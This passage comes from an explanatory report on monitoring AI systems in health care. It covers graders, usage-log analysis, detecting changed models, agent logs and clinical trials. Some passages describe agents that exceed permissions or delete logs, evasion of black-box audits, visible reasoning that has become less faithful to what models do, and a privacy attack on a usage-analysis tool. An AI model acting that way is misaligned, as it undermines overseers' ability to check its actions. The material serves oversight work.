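Users can't report errors they don't notice. Suppose 100 of the month's 2,000 notes leave out an important fact, and nurses notice and report one omission in ten, so the hospital gets ten complaints. If an update doubles the omissions to 200 but makes the notes more fluent, nurses may check them less carefully and notice only one in 20, and the hospital will still get ten complaints. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor generative AI in health care.

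The hospital therefore needs people to read a random sample of notes, including ones that nobody complained about. A nurse who checks 150 notes a month against the patients' records, at five minutes each, will spend 12.5 hours on the task. If 5% of notes have omissions, she will find seven or eight such notes a month on average. If the hospital investigates whenever she finds 13 or more, it will investigate in about one month in 25 when the rate hasn't changed, and in about three months out of four when the rate has doubled. An additional sample of high-risk notes, such as those about patients with drug allergies, will turn up more errors per hour, but the hospital should score it separately, like the constructed cases in the acceptance test.

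An automated grader can score all 2,000 notes for a few dollars, and the acceptance tests will have shown how often it agrees with clinicians. The errors it misses matter more in live use, because nobody reads most of the notes it passes. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight grader designs detected added or altered content well but were little better than chance at telling an intact clinical note from one with a fact removed. Telling the graders to check for completeness did not help, and having them check each fact in the transcript against the note helped only partly. In a test on advice about children's health, graders that gave a pass or fail verdict passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

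There is little evidence about which combination of these sources works best. Of the 78 publications in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. Most of the evidence on generative AI comes from outside academic journals, and some of it consists of vendors' claims about their own products.

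### Analysing usage logs without reading them

Nobody at the hospital has time to read thousands of questions a month, and a nurse who knows that her manager reads hers may stop asking the embarrassing ones. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. It works in six steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. Ordinary code adds facts such as the number of messages.
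2. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places answers with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the answers into groups.
3. The tool discards groups with too few conversations or too few user accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
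5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still reveals private information.
6. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow tasks, which analysts can browse.

By Tamkin and colleagues' estimate, analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

#### How well it works

To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a second test, with 19,488 conversations on 18 harmful subjects, it assigned 84% correctly. The researchers supplied the list of main topics in both tests, so the figures measure how well Clio sorts conversations into known categories, not how well it discovers unexpected uses. When Clio created its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions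 about geopolitics into a group about explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems.

Reviewers also checked 200 summaries of real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations in which the summary left out some of the requests. In a review of 5,904 group assignments, about 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there.

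An automated privacy checker found identifying information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The checker was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

Grouping conversations can reveal problems that no single conversation would. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's automated safety filters had been wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs. For safety work, however, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. A hospital that wants to use such a tool both to learn about usage and to investigate misconduct should tell its nurses about both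 purposes.

#### What usage logs cannot show

Clio analyses conversations, not what people do afterwards, so it cannot show whether a nurse acted on an answer or whether the patient benefited. It also works better for common patterns than for rare ones. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke the company's rules on election integrity. In a sample of 250,000, 0.002% is five conversations, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%. A hospital looking for something equally rare would also need an extremely accurate grader. In a sample that size, a grader that wrongly flagged one conversation in 1,000 would produce about 250 false flags alongside the five real cases.

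The results also depend on the wording of the questions. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. These included the Stanford and Oxford studies of friction and pushback. The groups first tried their questions on a public collection of conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had caused errors in the model's answers.

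Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how the results can mislead. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation without offering "nothing" as an option, the model will report a fault in every one. Group titles tend to be exaggerated, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and about 10% of conversations cover several topics but are placed in only one group. The 2024 accuracy figures apply to questions about a conversation's topic. Anthropic did not validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings, which is a reason to treat the Oxford findings with caution.

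Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. The hospital could label every conversation "yes", "no" or "unclear" for whether the nurse wanted a drug dose, and compare the counts from month to month. It could separately use open-ended groups to look for new uses that should have their own category.

Privacy protection is less certain than the 2024 figures suggest. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results of the 2026 studies and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the tool and extracted medical details from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted. Anthropic considers attacks that plant conversations possible but impractical against its live system.

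A single hospital also faces a harder trade-off than Anthropic does. If it has 300 nurses and hides any group of fewer than 20, it will never see a dangerous habit confined to a ward with 15 nurses.

Anthropic left business customers out of both the 2024 analysis and the 2026 studies, so a deployer cannot use them to learn about its own staff. Vendors do offer customers reports on their own use. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) describes reports on what work staff do with Claude and where, and surveys that collect their feedback. The hospital can learn from such a report that nurses ask about drug doses, but somebody still has to check whether the answers are right.

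### Detecting a changed model from outside

Most deployers have what Vadlamani and colleagues call black-box access. They can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model. They can still look for changes by repeating the same prompts, as in the drift experiments described earlier.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and its accuracy in recognizing prime numbers as prime fell from 98% to 2%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

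The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour does not prove a loss of ability. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as written. Because every number in the test was prime, a model that only switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would show the same drop in accuracy. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, and accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

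The objection is right about the model's ability, but new formatting marks can still cause problems for a deployer. If the hospital's software passes the model's output straight to another program, the marks can prevent that program from reading it.

#### Comparing repeated answers

Later tests check only whether the model has changed at all. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester has to compare distributions of answers rather than single answers.

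Suppose the hospital describes an invented patient and asks for a one-word reply, "urgent" or "routine". The old model replies "urgent" 70% of the time and the new one 60%. A test at the 5% level will detect the difference only about a third of the time with 100 replies from each model, but about nine times in ten with 500 from each. If the vendor also supplies token probabilities (the model's probability for each possible next piece of text), the hospital can see the 70% and 60% directly. A few repeats are then enough to show how much these figures vary between identical requests.

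The choice of prompt matters just as much. If a small update shifts the model's log-odds for an answer by a fixed amount, detecting the shift takes about 25 times as many replies when the model gives that answer 99% of the time as when it gives it half the time. A good prompt for detecting changes is therefore one where the model gives the answer about half the time, the opposite of what a tester would choose to measure accuracy.

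*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared commercial services with reference copies of the open models they were supposed to be running. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77% across a range of alterations. The paper then applied the test to 31 services running Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them differed from the reference.

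*You've Changed* (2025) compares measurable features of the text instead. The researchers had several OpenAI models each write 2,000 fictional reviews, 100 of each of 20 types, and tested whether the features had the same distribution for different models. With samples of that size, a gap of 4.3 percentage points or more between two distributions would be significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The vendor may also switch models while the tester is still collecting text, which the researchers simulated by replacing a growing share of one model's reviews with another's.

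*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to detect a vendor that secretly substitutes a different model. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model, has it answer each prompt many times, and checks where the vendor's answer ranks among the copy's answers on some score. If the two models are the same, the vendor's answer should be equally likely to fall at any rank. If the vendor tried to evade the test by sending only one request in five to a cheaper model, the difference in the answers would shrink to a fifth, and the auditor would need about 25 times as many requests to detect it. The vendor could also recognise test prompts and treat them differently, so the prompts should look like ordinary traffic. A hospital can use this method only if it has a trusted copy, which rules out most commercial models.

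*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) considers an ordinary customer who has no such copy, and tries to use few requests so that frequent checks remain affordable. Its experiments cover realistic changes such as fine-tuning (further training) and pruning (removing parts of the model), as well as live services.

Like drift detectors, these tests also react to harmless changes, so the hospital can best use a detected change as a trigger to rerun its acceptance test, which can show whether the notes have become worse.

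### Has the system changed, or its grader?

If an automated grader begins to give lower scores, the notes may have become worse or the grader may have changed. The earlier example involved a grader that approves 90% of good notes and 30% of bad ones. When 90% of notes are good, it approves 84% of them. Suppose the figure drops to 75%. That would happen if the share of good notes fell to 75%:

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 75%

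It would also happen if the notes were as good as ever and an update had made the grader stricter, so that it approved only 80% of good notes:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 75%

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend two checks that together can separate these explanations. In the first, the hospital has the grader rescore a fixed set of old notes that clinicians have labelled. In the second, clinicians label a sample of new notes. Suppose the fixed set contains 200 good notes and 100 bad ones, and the grader originally approved 180 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones, or 210 in all. If it still approves about 210, it has probably not changed, and if it approves about 190, it has become stricter. Clinicians who label 100 new notes should find about 90 good ones if quality has held up and about 75 if it has fallen, a difference much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

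| Grader's verdicts on the fixed notes | Clinicians' verdicts on new notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Worse | The system or the mix of patients has changed |
| Changed | Unchanged | The grader has changed |
| Changed | Worse | Both have changed |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The new notes differ in a way that the grader misjudges |

As the last row shows, the fixed notes are not enough by themselves, because they cannot show whether the grader still works on this month's patients. The reverse problem is more dangerous, because the grader's scores can hold steady while clinicians find more and more notes without follow-up instructions.

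Some changes to a grader are easy to overlook. Abou Mrad and colleagues count any vendor update to the underlying model as a new version of the grader, even if the product name stays the same. In an audit of three commercial systems that write clinical notes, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The hospital should therefore log the grader's model version and full instructions with every score.

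Scores can also rise because staff have tuned the system to suit the grader. Each time the hospital tries several sets of instructions and keeps the highest-scoring one, it favours notes whose faults the grader misses. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, new instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when measured by one grader, but by only 13.1 when measured by a grader from another model family. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Clinicians who don't know which version wrote each note should make the final comparison, on cases not used for tuning.

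For continuous monitoring, Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest applying a CUSUM chart to the rate at which clinicians disagree with the grader. A breach would prompt a review of the system, the grader, the marking scheme and the mix of patients. They say this proposal still needs testing. They also warn that if a faulty grader blocks unsafe notes, the hospital should make sure its fallback works before switching the grader off.

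### Following an agent's steps

Suppose version 3 orders the right blood test for the right patient, but the log shows that it also opened the records of two other patients with the same surname, submitted the order three times and cancelled the duplicates. A check of the final order would find nothing wrong, but the agent has breached two patients' privacy and could easily have left a duplicate order in place. Naveed and colleagues list other problems that a check of the final answer can miss, including loops, needless or invalid tool calls (requests from the agent to other programs, such as the laboratory's ordering system) and partly finished tasks.

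The hospital can calculate most of the useful measures from a log of tool calls.

| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks that leave the hospital's records in the right state | Failed or partly finished tasks |
| Tool calls per completed task | Needless steps |
| Repeated calls with identical inputs | Loops |
| Share of calls that a tool rejects | Invalid inputs |
| Records opened for patients not involved in the task | Unnecessary access to data |
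| Blocked actions, and actions without a required approval | Attempts to exceed permissions |
| Time and cost per completed task | Waste |
| Orders that a doctor cancels within a day | Wrong or unnecessary orders |

These measures can change while the success rate stays the same. If an update raises the average from 8 tool calls per order to 12 and the agent still completes 95% of its orders, a monitor of final results will show no change. The hospital should look at the spread as well as the average. An average of 12 could mean that every run takes 12 calls, or that 99% of runs take 8 and the rest get stuck in loops of about 400. A hard limit on calls would stop the loops but wouldn't help if every run takes four extra calls.

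An agent can take fewer steps by skipping necessary ones. If it stops checking for an existing order before placing a new one, it will look more efficient, but the laboratory will receive duplicate orders. The hospital should therefore list the steps that every run must include, such as confirming the patient's identity, and count the runs that skip them.

Simple rules can handle much of this checking. For every run, a program can check whether each record the agent opened belongs to the patient concerned. The hospital needs a grader or a clinician only for checks that require interpretation, such as whether a result from last week made a new test unnecessary. The grader then has to see the actions and tool calls as well as the conversation. At 30 seconds a step, reading a whole 20-step run takes ten minutes, so reviewing 1,000 runs a month would take 167 hours. The hospital could instead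 review every run that included a blocked action, along with a random 30 of the others.

The log should come from the tools and the records system, because an agent's own account may leave out its mistakes. It should be stored where the agent has no permission to write. Otherwise an agent with broad access could delete it, as in the security agencies' scenario about firewall logs.

Many agents also produce visible reasoning, which is text the model writes to work through a task before it acts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this text has become a less complete guide to what AI systems are doing. The reasoning can help a reviewer understand why an agent took a strange step, but the agent's actions still need checking even when its reasoning looks normal.

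The timing of a check matters more for agents than for notes, because an agent's action may take effect before anyone reads the log. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that triggers automatic safeguards or human review when it detects a mistake or an unauthorised action, but cautions that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. The hospital can reserve such checks for steps that are hard to undo. For example, the software should hold a duplicate blood test order before a nurse draws the blood, but review of a needless search of the patient's own record can wait until the monthly review.

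## Trials of people working with AI systems

The invented hospital's software pages a nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor. The hospital needs to know how well nurses and software perform together, and it can't work this out from how accurate each is alone. Suppose that nurses alone are right about 85% of patients, that the software alone is right about 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. Both are then right about 76.5% of patients, both are wrong about 1.5%, and they disagree about the other 22%. The combination would be right 98.5% of the time if nurses always settled disagreements correctly, but only 76.5% of the time if they always settled them incorrectly, which is worse than nurses without the software.

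Early experiments suggested that people often choose badly between their own judgment and an AI system's. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. The experiments mostly predate current language models, so the averages are out of date. The comparison with the better of the two is still worth copying, because a hospital that only compares nurses with and without AI software will not notice if the software alone would have done better than both.

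### Measuring reliance, fatigue and skill

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Alert fatigue means people respond less to alerts after receiving many of them, especially false ones. Loss of skill means people become less capable without the system.

| Problem | Measure | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Share of wrong advice that people accept | A nurse skips a check on a sick patient because the software rates the risk as low |
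| Under-reliance | Share of right advice that people reject | A nurse dismisses an alert about a patient who is deteriorating |
| Alert fatigue | Response to comparable alerts over time | Nurses answer 70% of true alerts within ten minutes in January and 55% in June |
| Loss of skill | Performance with the system switched off | Nurses recognise fewer sick patients unaided than they did before the software arrived |

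Many deployers track only how often staff accept a system's advice, and that figure can hide a serious decline. For example, nurses might call a doctor after 800 of the month's 2,000 alerts in both January and December.

| | True alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | All alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 320 of 400 (80%) | 480 of 1,600 (30%) | 40% |
| December | 200 of 400 (50%) | 600 of 1,600 (37.5%) | 40% |

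By December the nurses are rejecting more correct advice and accepting more incorrect advice, but their overall acceptance rate is the same. To fill in such a table, the hospital has to know which alerts were true. It can't tell from outcomes alone, because a true alert looks like a false alarm when staff treat the patient in time. Clinicians have to judge a sample of alerts from the notes available when each alert was sent.

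Some people who accept wrong advice would have made the same mistake without it. If nurses overlook 25% of sick patients whom the software wrongly rates as low risk, and 10% of similar patients when they see no rating, only 15 of the 25 percentage points are due to the software. Wrong advice can have a large effect even on experts, as it did on the radiologists in the mammogram study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite.

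Measuring alert fatigue requires comparing responses to similar alerts. If an update doubles the number of false alerts, nurses may be sensible to respond to a smaller share of all alerts. A fall in their response rate to true alerts is more worrying. With 400 true alerts a month, the fall from 70% to 55% in the table is more than four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

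### Whether people do better with the system

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way of sharing work between radiologists and AI software. In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, the software read the mammograms first, assigned each one to one or two radiologists, and helped them look for cancer. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports group sizes of 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 with standard reading. Researchers assigned the women at random between April 2021 and December 2022.

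*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Counting them is slow, but it reveals cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed.

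| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, which they defined as an increase of less than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore narrowly met the criterion, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

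The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported earlier results showing that radiologists had 44% less reading to do and that the programme detected 29% more cancers without more false positives.

The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because most of the additional cancers found with AI would probably not have come to light within two years. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, a difference of 80, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. Finding the additional cancers early may save lives, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75, compared with 89), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report this only descriptively, not as a tested result.

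A clinic that wants the same benefits has to copy the MASAI workflow as well as buy the software. MASAI did not test letting the software replace a radiologist entirely or giving every mammogram to a single reader.

### From better decisions to better outcomes

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested a language-model assistant called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checked the patient's record at key points in each visit. It showed a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians had to acknowledge the pop-up but could then ignore it.

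*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the assistant with 18,990 visits to clinicians who did not. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to the two groups within each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main study period, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

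These gains depended on how Penda introduced the assistant as well as on the model. The assistant also ran silently for clinicians without access to it, so Penda could compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red warning. In the first weeks the rate was 35–40% in both groups, which suggests that clinicians with the assistant were ignoring many of its warnings. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the assistant and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could easily be chance, and 13% after that.

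Comparison with the silent mode also suggests that clinicians learned what the assistant would flag. The share of visits in which the assistant's first check was already red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the warnings, but stayed at 45–50% among those who did not. It is unknown whether the lower share would last without the assistant, because nobody switched it off for the clinicians who saw the warnings.

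The error rates warrant caution. The physicians judged written records, and an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Physicians still found treatment errors in 34% of the visits that ended with a green tick, compared with 68% of those that ended in red. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

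#### The trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same network that measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither the unadjusted nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect.

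The two results probably differ because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the assistant saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the unadjusted comparison mixes the effect of the clinic with that of the assistant. A deployer can expect the same problem on its wards, and should decide how to adjust for it before seeing any results.

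The researchers estimate that the assistant prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Reviewers again gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of clinicians who had the assistant. The trial therefore supports the earlier finding about the quality of records, but does not show whether patients recovered more often. The researchers saw fewer failures than they had expected, and note that a trial of hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

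The trial also provides some of the best data on reliance. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and how clinicians responded to them:

- The panel judged 918 pieces of advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.
- Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.
- The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases.

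Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses involved following it partly or not at all. Under-reliance was therefore the larger problem in these clinics. Over-reliance is much harder to estimate because the advice was poor in only 42 cases. Even if clinicians had followed it in half of those cases, the true rate of following poor advice could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%.

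Under-reliance may help explain why the trial found no clear benefit. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the advice. It also began four days after that study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may have kept habits they learned from the assistant, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

Pushing staff to accept more advice risks making them accept wrong advice too. For example, a clinician ranked on unresolved red warnings can improve their ranking by following every warning, including the wrong ones. A deployer that rewards acceptance should therefore also track how often staff accept advice that reviewers consider wrong.

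### Skill with the system switched off

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Software that marks suspected growths on the screen has raised this rate in many trials. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to such software performed without it.

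Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors performed all of these examinations.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
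| Afterwards, with it switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with it switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the centres had compared only examinations from the later period, they would have concluded that the software raised detection by about 3 points. But the rate with the software on was no higher than the doctors' original rate, and may have been lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials could have overstated the benefit of AI if their doctors also did worse on the days without it.

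#### Objections

The study is observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, partly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain that the heavier workload could have tired or rushed the doctors. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

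Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether the doctors were hurrying. The centre with the highest original rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points, and some of that could be a return to normal after an unusually good autumn. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

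Other studies are more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese hospital that installed the software in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched examinations over three years, detection without the software did not decline. The study was also observational and covered only one hospital, but it lasted much longer than the Polish one.

Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, avoided using a comparison group that had become used to AI. They gave the devices to randomly selected US veterans' hospitals, so doctors at the other hospitals did not routinely use them. Across more than 334,000 examinations, adenoma detection rose by 4 points at hospitals with the devices and fell slightly at the others, according to the American Gastroenterological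 Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. A loss of unaided skill in the comparison group is therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit, though the result doesn't rule out a loss of skill among the doctors who had the devices.

In reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as generating a hypothesis that others need to test, which is a fair reading of the evidence. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the software fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

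### Why users' own estimates are not enough

Asking staff whether a system helps them is easy, but their answers can be wrong. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with experienced software developers. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether a developer could use AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

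This result applies to tools from early 2025, and METR's later data suggest that it no longer holds. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

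METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the keenest AI users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

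Once hospital nurses like a system, they may also refuse to join a comparison that requires working without it, or keep the hardest patients out of the comparison. A fair comparison is easiest to run before the system becomes part of everyone's routine.

Surveys can still be useful if the questions are precise. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the *value* of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded (METR, 2026). One reason for such a gap is that people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing. For example, nurses using version 2 might write twice as many notes without their colleagues learning more about the patients.

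METR's staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. The researchers also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. They could see public results from two of the seven and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Penda's clinicians were just as positive. All the clinicians who had the assistant and answered a survey said it improved the care they gave, and three quarters called the improvement substantial. The physicians' ratings support the view that care improved, but nobody could have learned from the survey that the effect on patients was too small or too uncertain for a trial of more than 9,000 people to detect.

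### What a deployer can measure on its own

The hospital can adapt several of these methods without running a large trial.

#### Logging advice, decisions and outcomes separately

For each alert, the hospital should record what the software advised, what the nurse did and when, and what happened to the patient. If it keeps only the final decision, it can't tell whether a nurse followed good advice, ignored bad advice or had already decided. Penda audited an early version of its assistant on 100 visits by comparing the clinician's notes before the advice, the advice, and the notes afterwards. The hospital could do the same with version 2 of its software, which writes notes.

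The log can also include the nurse's first impression, but asking for it changes how she works. The hospital might ask for it on a random 5% of alerts, before she sees the risk score. That would provide 100 first impressions a month and add little to the workload.

#### Testing staff on known cases

The software's real errors may be too rare or too hard to identify for a good estimate of over-reliance, so the hospital can create errors in a training session that uses old records. Using fake pages on a live ward instead would take nurses away from real patients. Suppose 60 nurses each judge six sick patients from these records. They see right advice from the software for two patients, wrong advice for two, and no advice for two. At five minutes a case, the exercise takes 30 hours of nurses' time in total.

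If nurses overlook 25% of patients when the advice is wrong and 10% with no advice, the 15-point difference is about three times its standard error. The cases should rotate between the three conditions so that differences in difficulty don't look like effects of the advice. Nurses are likely to be more careful in a test than on a night shift, so the exercise will probably understate the problem.

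#### Reviewing overrides

An override is a decision to reject the system's advice. In the January example, nurses rejected 1,200 alerts, 80 of which were true. Two clinicians could each review all 80, plus a random 50 of the others, in about 22 hours at ten minutes a case. The reviewers should not know what happened to the patient, because a decision that was reasonable at the time looks careless to someone who knows the patient died.

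Reviewers also need a sample of cases in which the nurse agreed with the software. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend this for automated graders, because two sides that agree may have made the same mistake. The reasons for overrides matter as much as their number. If nurses keep rejecting alerts about patients who have just had surgery, the software may be misreading normal recovery as deterioration, and the hospital should ask the provider to fix the software before retraining the nurses.

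#### Testing unaided skill

A hospital that uses software to score patients needs nurses who can score them by hand when the software fails. It can test the nurses on old records before the software arrives and once or twice a year afterwards. Each test needs about 290 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of sick patients the nurses recognise. If the hospital skips the first test, it will have no baseline and can only watch for further decline.

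Results for individuals are much less reliable. The 19 Polish doctors each performed an average of about 42 unaided examinations before the software arrived and 34 afterwards. For a doctor with that many examinations, the margin of error on the change would be about 20 percentage points, so a manager who used these figures to identify who had lost skill would mostly be measuring chance.

### What a trial result cannot settle

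Each trial result applies to one version of a system, at particular sites, in one period. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of a product called Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). The last women joined in December 2022 and the final results appeared in January 2026, so a clinic that buys the product now may well receive a later version. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better than the one they tested. An update could also make a system's wrong answers more persuasive, which an accuracy test would not reveal.

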